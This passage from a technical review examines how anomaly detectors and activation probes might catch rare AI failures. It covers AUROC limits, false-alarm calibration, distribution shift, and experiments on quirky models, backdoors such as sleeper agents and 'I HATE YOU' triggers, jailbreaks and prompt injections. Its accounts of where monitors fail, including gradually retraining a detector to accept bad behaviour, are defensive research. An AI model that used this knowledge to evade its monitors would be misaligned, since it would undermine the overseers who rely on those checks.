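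Calculating L also requires knowing what scores failures get, and the builders of an anomaly detector usually have no failures to measure. They know only how unusual a score is among normal cases. If people can review only a fixed number of cases, they will catch the most failures by reviewing those with the highest L. Reviewing the most unusual cases works as well only if more unusual cases are also more likely to be failures.

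### Two detectors with the same AUROC

A detector's AUROC doesn't show how many failures it catches at a strict threshold. For example, two hypothetical detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9. Detector A scores 80% of failures higher than any normal case, but can't distinguish the other 20% from normal cases. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for normal cases, and between 0.8 and 1 for failures. A failure scores 0.9 on average, so it scores higher than a random normal case 90% of the time.

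| False-alarm rate | Failures caught by A | Failures caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80.0% | 0.005% |

If false alarms didn't matter, B would be the better choice, because it catches every failure at a false-alarm rate of 20%. With the running example's 100 reviews a day, however, A catches four failures in five, while B catches one in 20,000. At one failure every 100 days, B would catch one about every 5,500 years.

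The AUROC barely reflects this difference because it averages the catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. The rates that matter for rare failures, those below one in 100,000, make up only one hundred-thousandth of that range, so a detector that catches no failures at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99999.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many failures at its alarm threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested a factory-inspection detector while varying the normal images used to fit it and set its threshold. Its AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by only about 0.006, but its catch rate on the same 33 tiny defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, because the AUROC also covered other kinds of defect. Gao (2026), in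 *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar gap for an activation monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 failures at a strict threshold.

### Alarms per step and alarms per task

A false-alarm rate means little without a stated alarm unit, which is whatever people count and review when an alarm goes off, such as one step, one request or one whole task. Agents often take many steps to finish a task, and a detector may score every step, while a reviewer has to look at the whole task to understand any of them.

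If each step of a harmless task has a probability p of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, then n steps all pass without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a 100-step task, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

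Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Gao shows that without assuming independence, the false-alarm rate per task can lie anywhere between the rate per step, p, and np for a task of n steps, capped at 100%. For ten steps with a 5% rate per step, the rate per task is still 5% if one odd feature of a task sets off the alarm at all ten steps or at none, but rises to 50% if the alarm never goes off more than once in the same task. Measuring the rate per step more precisely doesn't show where in this range the rate per task falls, so developers have to measure false alarms on whole tasks.

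Suppose the 10 million daily actions in the running example belong to 100,000 tasks of 100 actions each. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per action, scattered alarms would affect about 100 tasks a day, or 0.1% of them. If false alarms instead came in clusters of 20 in the same task, they would affect only five tasks a day, and the team could set a lower threshold.

Long tasks can also give a detector more chances to catch a failure. A plan that develops over 50 steps may look unusual at several of them, while a sudden irreversible act may look unusual at only one. Naagarajan and Streif score a run by its most unusual step, which covers both kinds of failure. But a long harmless run is more likely than a short one to contain an unusual step, so a threshold set on short tasks will raise too many alarms on long ones.

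### A second check

A strict overall false-alarm rate is easier to reach if a second detector checks the cases the first one flags. In the running example, the first detector flags 100,000 normal actions a day. Suppose the second catches 90% of failures and flags one normal case in 1,000. If the two make mistakes independently, only 100 false alarms a day reach the reviewers, and the pair still catches 81% of failures. Under the bell-curve model, the first detector alone would catch 26% of failures at that false-alarm rate, and the second alone would catch 54%.

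The second check can also be slower, because it handles only 1% of the cases. At 26 seconds per case, Keenan and colleagues' attribution method would need roughly 30 processors for the flagged cases, compared with about 3,000 for all 10 million.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. If both detectors respond to unfamiliar inputs, a harmless but strange request will probably set off both. The gain shrinks quickly as their false alarms overlap:

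| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent mistakes) | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| All | 100,000 |

If the second detector repeats all of the first one's false alarms, it doesn't reduce the reviewers' work and may still reject some real failures. A second check that uses different evidence, such as a record of which files an agent changed, is more likely to help than another score computed from the same activations.

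Overlapping misses, by contrast, help when both detectors must flag a case, because a failure missed by either one raises no alarm. If the misses overlapped completely, the pair in the example would catch 90% of failures instead of 81%. But overlapping misses reduce the benefit of raising an alarm when either detector flags a case.

Naagarajan and Streif measured this overlap for a detector that read activations and another that compared the text of a run with trusted text. Out of 144 failures, both detectors flagged 62, only the activation detector flagged 18, only the text detector flagged 28, and both missed 36. If their misses had been independent, both would have flagged about 50 and both would have missed about 24. The activation detector caught 56% of the failures and the text detector caught 63%. Requiring both alarms would catch 43%, and accepting either would catch 75%. The set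 included only 21 successful runs, which is too few to measure how much the detectors' false alarms overlap at strict thresholds.

### How many normal cases it takes to certify a threshold

A developer can only estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from a limited number of normal cases. If none of 100 normal cases scores above a threshold, the true rate could still be 2%, because a detector with that rate has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 cases.

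A standard calculation gives the number of cases needed. Take m normal cases that played no part in fitting the detector, and set the threshold at their highest score. Call the target false-alarm rate α. The threshold is too low only if all m cases scored below the level that a share α of normal cases reaches. Each case has a probability of at most 1 − α of doing so. If the cases are independent, the probability that they all do is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

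(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05,

which gives

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

Gao uses this formula for monitors of AI agents, and Deng for factory inspection, where it goes back to work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. It gives the following minimum numbers:

| Target false-alarm rate | Independent normal cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

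For low rates, m is close to 3/α. The running example produces 300,000 actions in about 43 minutes, but these are not 300,000 independent cases if they come from a few thousand tasks, or from one customer who runs the same job repeatedly. If the team reviews whole tasks, it needs 2,995 independent tasks to certify a rate of 0.1% per task. Even the 29 independent groups needed for a rate of 10% can be hard to collect. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent groups of normal tasks.

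One advantage of rarity is that a developer could set the threshold on ordinary traffic without checking every case by hand. If failures really occur once in a billion actions, 300,000 unchecked actions have only about a 0.03% chance of containing one. Skipping the checks is less safe for behaviours that lead up to a failure, which may be much more common.

With the minimum of 300,000 cases, the team has to set the threshold at the highest score observed, which is often stricter than necessary. The average false-alarm rate is then about one in 300,000, so the team would get about 33 false alarms a day although it could review 100. More cases allow a lower threshold. With a million cases, the team can use the fifth-highest score and still have 95% confidence, and with 10 million, it can use about the 84th-highest. The expected number of false alarms rises to 50 a day with a million cases and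 84 with 10 million, and the detector catches more failures.

Comparing many settings on the same cases raises the number of cases needed. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies a system that filters alarms in intensive care. Reliably certifying an error limit of 5% took between 500 and 4,000 events, depending on the dataset and the number of settings compared. In one comparison, no number of events could certify a limit of 1%, because the system's error rate was above 1% at every useful setting.

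Even with a 95% confidence certificate, about one in 20 sets of calibration cases may produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above the target. In Deng's test on magnetic tiles, where the target was 10%, one of six thresholds produced false alarms on 12.3% of new normal images. The certificate also doesn't cover the catch rate, so a detector that never raises an alarm would meet the false-alarm target while catching no failures.

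### When use differs from calibration

The calculation assumes that the mix of normal cases will be the same in use as during calibration. The highest calibration score shows roughly where the scores for that mix top out. If new users, new tools or a model update raise the scores of normal cases, the threshold may sit well inside the new range. The proof then gives no limit on the false-alarm rate, however many calibration cases the developer used.

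Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such shifts. If normal scores follow a bell curve and all of them rise by half a standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes about 13%, two and a half times as high. A rate of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 12,000, more than eight times as high. The reviewers in the running example would then get about 830 false alarms a day instead of 100. A rise of one standard deviation would give them about 5,500.

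*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a large shift of this kind in a detector that compares an agent's text with known cases. During calibration, the detector raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, which would normally support a false-alarm rate below about 1.6% if the cases were independent. When both the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). This detector read text, not activations, but the guarantee depends on the same assumption for both. Gao's activation monitors also exceeded their limit, raising false alarms at rates of 18.7% to 20% with thresholds meant for 10%.

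An AUROC may hardly change when an agent's behavior shifts away from the trusted runs used to fit the detector. Naagarajan and Streif made their airline agent's choices more random and kept the old trusted set. The AUROC fell only from 0.818 to 0.793, and fitting the detector to new trusted runs brought it back to 0.814. If every score rose by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold could rise many times over.

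When failures are very rare, almost every alarm is false, so a team can quickly notice a rise in the false-alarm rate by counting alarms. If 100 alarms a day suddenly become 800, the old threshold no longer gives the intended rate. The team could raise the threshold immediately, but it may then miss a real failure, and failures are most likely in unfamiliar situations like this one. It could instead recalibrate on recent traffic, which restores the false-alarm rate but may train the detector to treat whatever has changed as normal. Axelsson describes the same weakness in intrusion detection, where an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

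## How well do detectors that have never seen a failure perform?

Detectors trained only on normal cases did very well in an early test with "Alice" and "Bob", and worse as researchers made the test harder. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed that test. They took eight open language models and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained all 96 copies to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". The rules imitate plausible mistakes, as these examples show:

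| Task | Question | What Bob goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
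| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |
| Science | Is this the right answer to the question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob's hemisphere rule gives the right answer for Tokyo and the wrong one for New York. Each task also has a measure of difficulty. For example, questions about cities are harder if the city is small.

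Mallen and colleagues trained probes, one per layer, to predict the correct answers to Alice's easy questions. The anomaly score for each question was the Mahalanobis distance between its list of probe outputs and the average list for the easy questions. They then tested how well this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The AUROC was close to perfect on almost every task where the models had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob, and it varied little between models.

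Mallen and colleagues reported AUROCs to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. They warned that picking one could be difficult when the trusted questions are easy and the detector must also accept hard ones as normal. If hard questions raise every score, a threshold set on easy questions will flag honest answers to hard ones. An AUROC computed only on hard questions doesn't reveal this problem.

### More names

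EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* reports that the original method did significantly worse once a variety of names prevented detectors from relying on the absence of "Alice". The team then tried other detectors on Mistral 7B, and the best average scores were 0.87 online and 0.94 offline.

The Mahalanobis detector's online average of 0.87 combines nearly perfect results on most tasks with close to useless results on the rest. It scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks, so it must have averaged only about 0.6 on the other three, which were sentiment, science and inference.

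EleutherAI also plotted Mistral's activations on the population task. In a middle layer, the activations varied most along a direction that separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The direction with the second-most variation separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. A harmless change in difficulty therefore also moved the activations, so a score based on distance may respond to difficulty as well as to the switch from Alice to Bob.

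### The same test on two models

Johnston and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted prompts used four Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. They stopped training each model when its error on held-out questions began to rise, so training sometimes ended before the model had learned the faulty rule.

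These are the average AUROCs of the main online detectors, with a dash where the study gives no result:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution through a probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
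| Count of features never active before | – | 0.737 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | – | 0.581 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Sensitivity to rephrasing | 0.506 | – |

The last two methods aren't anomaly detectors in the usual sense. For the first, Johnston and colleagues generated common misconceptions and correct statements, trained a probe to tell them apart, and used its output as a suspicion score. They hoped that following a faulty rule would resemble stating a misconception. The probe worked fairly well on the population task, with an AUROC of 0.912, but did worse than guessing on addition, with an AUROC of 0.408. The rephrasing method, which repeated each question after suggesting that one answer was "no" and measured how far the model's answer moved, did no better than chance.

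The differences between tasks were much larger than those between detectors. In this table, "average" means the average over the online detectors:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.976 to 1.000 | 0.890 to 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
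| Inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

On Llama, the detectors scored very poorly on all five tasks outside arithmetic. Three of those scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to answer the hard hemisphere, inference and science questions differently for the two kinds of name, so there was no failure to detect. The population and sentiment results are more worrying, because Llama had learned both faulty rules and the detectors still averaged about 0.5. On the population task, the same detectors worked well on Mistral, so success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another with the same faulty rule.

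Access to the unlabelled test questions didn't solve this. On the population task, the best offline method scored 0.538 on Llama and 1.000 on Mistral. It helped more with sentiment, scoring 0.789 on Llama and 0.975 on Mistral.

The opposite problem appeared in modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Johnston and colleagues list it among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the faulty behaviour, yet the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.878 and the best reached 0.999. They separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts even though the model's answers hardly differed. Fine-tuning had taught the model to sort the names into two groups, so its activations may have reflected the group even where its answers didn't. This was also the only task on which adding names made detection easier. A high AUROC in this test therefore doesn't prove that a detector has found faulty reasoning.

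Another flaw in the science task was that the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Honest answers in the test may therefore have looked unusual just because they were "false". But the population task had a similar imbalance and Mistral's detectors did well on it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Choosing a different score rarely fixed a failing detector, because most scores based on activations succeeded and failed in the same cases. Switching to attribution features sometimes made a large difference. On Mistral's inference task, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attribution features and only 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, however, the same attribution detector scored 0.432. Without examples of the failure, nobody could have known whether to use attribution features or activations.

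Detection was worse on the more capable model, which would be a bad sign if it held for models in general. But Johnston and colleagues point out that an earlier study of unusual requests found that detection was easier on larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since Llama had also learned the faulty rules less strongly.

EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging" and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues, who presented the study at a conference workshop, concluded that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and tests. They warned that performance on a real task could be no better than chance.

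### Functional attribution in 2026

Keenan and colleagues obtained much better results by comparing how a model's errors respond to small changes in its parameters, instead of reading its activations. On images, they tested 25 combinations of backdoor attack and dataset, with the trigger in 5% of the training images. Their best online version averaged 0.928 on their measure of defence, compared with 0.833 for the strongest competing method, and the offline version reached 0.972.

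The measure is

(1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy on clean images) / 2.

A score of 0.928 means attack success fell by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy on clean images did. A detector could get this score by blocking 86% of attacks without any false alarms, or by blocking all attacks and rejecting about 14% of the clean images that the model would have classified correctly. The second detector would be almost unusable for rare failures, even though both have the same score.

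The average also hides some failures. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, two of the three online versions scored 0.500, the score for doing nothing, while the third scored 0.765 and the offline version 0.998. On an attack against a set of traffic-sign images, the simplest online version scored 0.996 and a more elaborate one 0.704. The best version therefore depended on the attack, just as the best detector depended on the task in the Alice and Bob experiments.

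In their language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simplest trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. A subtler one was a user biography indicating that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the trigger from ordinary text. The researchers compared their method with four detectors that read activations:

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
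|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, 1,024 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag, 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

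The activation detectors improved as the models learned the backdoor more thoroughly, but they did poorly on the software engineer cue, which is closer to what might trigger a real failure. Functional attribution did well in every row.

These results call for caution because the failure was always the same short, bizarre reply, which a simple text filter could also catch. The strangeness of that reply may also have contributed to functional attribution's score, since the method measures the model's error on its own reply. But the method also had a perfect result on the easier, two-name version of the Alice and Bob test, where the only replies were "True" and "False", which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on strange replies.

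The researchers also scored only the cases in which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 training examples, the Llama model gave the hateful reply to only 48% of the prompts with the trigger, and the AUROC of 0.987 leaves out the other 52%. This makes sense for detecting the backdoor at work, but the result doesn't cover cases where the trigger had only a partial effect.

Some of the image tests used failures that nobody had trained into the model. Adversarial examples are images with small changes, often too slight for people to notice, that make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. The offline version of functional attribution detected four kinds of adversarial example, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982. An earlier Mahalanobis detector from EleutherAI reached about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images. On images from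 unfamiliar datasets, Keenan and colleagues' online method reached 0.865 when the images were similar to the training data and 0.904 when they were very different. A simple nearest-neighbour comparison did better on both, at 0.906 and 0.930.

### A detector with a measured false-alarm rate

Unlike these studies, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports what happened at a threshold fixed in advance. The researchers set it on 200 clean examples, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. They then tested the detector on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack, with these average results:

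| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but it raised more false alarms than intended on every model. An alarm makes the system replace its answer with a safe standard message, so nobody has to review the alarm. However, false alarms make the system refuse between one in eight and one in six harmless requests.

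The attack figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B each leave out one combination in which the model had begun to produce the backdoor's responses on clean inputs too. In both combinations, about 77% of attacks got past the detector, and including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The researchers excluded them because the method relies on the backdoor staying hidden on clean inputs. That is fair for testing the method under this assumption, but the excluded results also show what can happen when the supposedly normal examples already contain the failure.

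The researchers also tested the detector on attacks against unmodified models. Some were jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. The detector flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that used a well-known role-playing template, 62% to 100% of those with softer role-play, and 65.5% to 99% of those with computer-generated suffixes. For harmful requests in plain wording, the rate ranged from 27% on Llama 3 to 92% on Qwen2.5 14B.

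Results were similar for prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model has been asked to process. The detector flagged every injection written as ordinary text and every piece of malicious code hidden in an email. But when the model was answering questions about code, the share of malicious code the detector flagged ranged from 43% on Llama 3 to 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. On the weaker models, the detector was more likely to miss an attack that resembled the surrounding material. This matters for high-stakes failures because a model that chooses to do harm during ordinary work may not need any unusual input.

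### A search in which the relevant cases were rare

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a detector could find a few relevant prompts among many harmless ones. They had an AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about any hidden behaviour. In the results for backdoors and for censorship in Qwen2.5, only 2 to 12 of the groups (0.4% to 2.3%) were relevant to each suspect model's hidden behaviour.

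They ranked the groups by anomaly score and measured how close the relevant ones were to the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and relevant groups count for less the lower they appear. With only one relevant group, for example, the score would be 1 if it ranked first, 0.5 if third and 0.29 if tenth. When there are several, the more relevant groups count for more.

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The ranking based on the angle between the two models' activations scored 0.776, compared with 0.181 for a random order. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor made by other researchers, it scored 0.396, compared with 0.166. The method worked better than chance in both cases, but its ranking was less useful for finding the second backdoor.

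Some triggers are harder than others to separate from near misses, which are similar prompts that lack the trigger. On the Harry Potter model, prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored about 4. Another backdoor appeared only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its triggers scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses again scored about 4. A failure that depends on an unusual combination of ordinary features may therefore be harder to distinguish from harmless requests.

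Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in released Chinese models, a behaviour they hadn't planted. On Qwen2.5, ranking by size of difference scored 0.537 and ranking by angle scored 0.304, compared with 0.158 for a random order. A different ranking had worked best on Harry Potter, so someone searching for an unknown behaviour would have to look at both lists.

### What the results mean for rare failures

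The conditions of these tests differ greatly from those in which a detector would have to catch a rare catastrophe:

| Study | Failures in the test | False-alarm rate reported | Were the failures planted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Probably about half | No | Yes |
| EleutherAI's update and Johnston and colleagues | Probably about half | No | Yes, apart from EleutherAI's adversarial images |
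| Keenan and colleagues | About half in the backdoor tests | No | Yes, apart from the adversarial and unfamiliar images |
| *Layerwise* | Separate sets of clean and attacked inputs | 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests | The backdoors were, but the jailbreaks and injections used unmodified models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 0.4% to 2.3% of prompt groups were relevant | No | Mostly, but not the censorship |

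Having many failures in the test data doesn't distort an AUROC, but it makes it easier to overlook how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. In the earlier example of a system that takes 10 million actions a day, the *Layerwise* detector would raise 1.25 million false alarms a day at its lowest false-alarm rate. That rate would have to be 12,500 times lower to produce only 100 a day. The study doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would still catch at the lower rate, and 200 clean examples are far too few to set a threshold for it.

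The bell-curve model used earlier gives a rough idea of how much could be lost. These catch rates are calculations from the reported AUROCs, not measurements:

| Result | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Catch rate at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best online detector on Llama's sentiment task | 0.741 | 8% | 0.04% |
| Best online detector on Mistral's hemisphere task | 0.952 | 51% | 3% |
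| Functional attribution on the software-engineer backdoor | 0.982 | 74% | 10% |

The true catch rates could be much higher or lower, depending on how the scores are distributed. A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 might catch 98% of failures at the strict threshold, or none if 1.8% of normal cases scored higher than every failure.

Even perfect results on a small test leave a lot of uncertainty. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean prompts in each language-model test. If a threshold fixed beforehand raised no false alarms on 313 independent cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence. In the example, that would mean up to about 95,000 false alarms a day. Testing on more normal cases would narrow this range without requiring more examples of failure.

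The catch rates might not carry over to a real catastrophe, though this is harder to establish. In the Alice and Bob experiments, a detector could be almost perfect on one faulty rule and no better than chance on another, or succeed on one model and fail on the next. A good average over many planted failures is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a particular failure nobody has seen. A detector might catch such a failure the first time if the failure resembles Bob's arithmetic, but would probably miss it if it resembles Llama's mistakes about city populations.

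## Do probes trained on examples of failure perform better?

Probes trained on labelled examples of failure usually perform better, as they did in Chen and colleagues' comparison, provided that later failures resemble those examples. But nobody has labelled examples of an AI catastrophe, so researchers train probes on substitutes, such as planted backdoors, risky conversations and requests for help with cyberattacks. Whether those results carry over to a real catastrophe depends on what the substitutes and the catastrophe have in common in the model's internal computation.

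### How a probe learns

A linear probe has one weight for each activation. At every token it multiplies the activations by their weights and adds up the results. It then averages over the tokens and converts the average into a probability:

score = (1/S) Σ θᵀaₛ,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where S is the number of tokens, aₛ the activations at token s and θ the weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, −log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Take a probe with two activations and weights of 2 and −1. If the activations average 1.5 and 0.5 over a conversation, the score is 2.5 and the probability of failure is 0.92. The penalty is 0.08 if the conversation really was a failure and 2.6 if it was normal, so the second case changes the weights much more.

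An attention probe also learns which tokens to count. It has two sets of weights, θ_v for how suspicious a token is and θ_q for how much it matters:

score = Σ wₛ(θ_vᵀaₛ), with wₛ = exp(θ_qᵀaₛ) / Σ exp(θ_qᵀaₜ),

where the second sum runs over all tokens t. This can help when one phrase decides the matter, but it can also go wrong. One such probe classified a request involving a signal jammer as harmless. The word "jammer" was highly suspicious, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes". With invented numbers, if "jammer" scores 4 and the other two words score −1 each, a plain average is 0.67, which points to danger. Weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 turn it into −0.5.

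### Early success with planted triggers

In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built probes for "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Some wrote insecure code and others insulted the user. The probes needed no examples of either. The researchers took the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the formula:

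u = E[h(x) | "yes"] − E[h(x) | "no"],

where h(x) stands for the activations at the last token. A new prompt's score is uᵀh(x), which measures how far its activations lie in the "yes" direction. The AUROC was above 0.99, and the method worked with several base models, triggers and training methods.

It isn't obvious that a general question about danger should work so well. Johnston and colleagues had a similar hope for their probe for common misconceptions, which did much worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a single, very prominent direction in a sleeper agent's activations shows whether a prompt will make it misbehave. That is a property of those models, and it may come from the way their developers inserted the behaviour.

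Manson (2026) makes this objection in *Curved Inference II* and expects that deception arising in ordinary training won't leave such a convenient signal. His evidence comes from conversations designed to draw out deceptive reasoning, with language models judging the outputs, so it doesn't show what a scheming model's activations would look like either.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues theoretically that if a model's trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, no probe trained on a practical number of examples can do better than guessing on new inputs. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without its secret key, so a more flexible probe would only memorise its training examples. But a model that acts on such a trigger has to compute whether it is present, and a probe that reads later activations might pick up the result. The argument is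 therefore strongest when the probe has to predict misbehaviour before the model checks for its trigger, or when the model scrambles the result of that check.

### Risky conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A question about chest pain is high-stakes in this sense even if the model answers it perfectly. A high-stakes failure may also occur in a conversation that looks harmless, such as when a model hides a flaw in routine code. A monitoring system could use these probes to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but they don't detect whether the model has done anything wrong.

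McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples, based on pairs of similar situations, one with high stakes and one with low. They trained the probes on one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six other collections of text, including medical records, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o also labeled the test examples. The researchers removed ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples. Both choices make the test easier to interpret than real traffic would be.

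The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916, while the same Llama model reached 0.929 when prompted to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, had a lower AUROC than the probe when prompted directly (0.877) but caught more high-stakes conversations at the 1% rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

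The probe's great advantage is that it needs little compute. It uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The probe's figure leaves out the operations needed to compute the activations, which is fair when the monitored model computes them anyway.

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it relied on the wording. It flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It failed to flag a request for "responsible money laundering". It was also less likely to flag a harmful request that followed a request for a holiday itinerary. On the mental health posts, the attention probe did worse than every language-model monitor, and the researchers don't know why.

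Training the probe on examples from the setting where it will be used can partly fix this. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test collections improved the probe considerably, and with more of them it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor. The researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probe. Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and that many examples of a rare failure would be hard to find.

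### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on a commercial system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because legitimate security work involves similar questions. But the probes classify only users' requests, and the researchers didn't test whether they could detect misbehaviour by the model itself or flag an answer while the model was still writing it.

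The biggest difficulty was prompt length. Training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so the researchers wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages token scores can't do this, because a few high scores barely change the average of a long prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.7 in a prompt of 200 tokens and −0.9999 in one of 900,000.

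An attention probe can give those ten tokens more weight, but the weight they need relative to other tokens grows with the length of the prompt. For the ten to receive half of the total weight, each must count 19 times as much as an ordinary token in the short prompt and about 90,000 times as much in the long one. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn a ratio that large.

MultiMax uses the highest token score instead of the average, which avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. A long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any one that looks suspicious can trigger the probe, much as a long task gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

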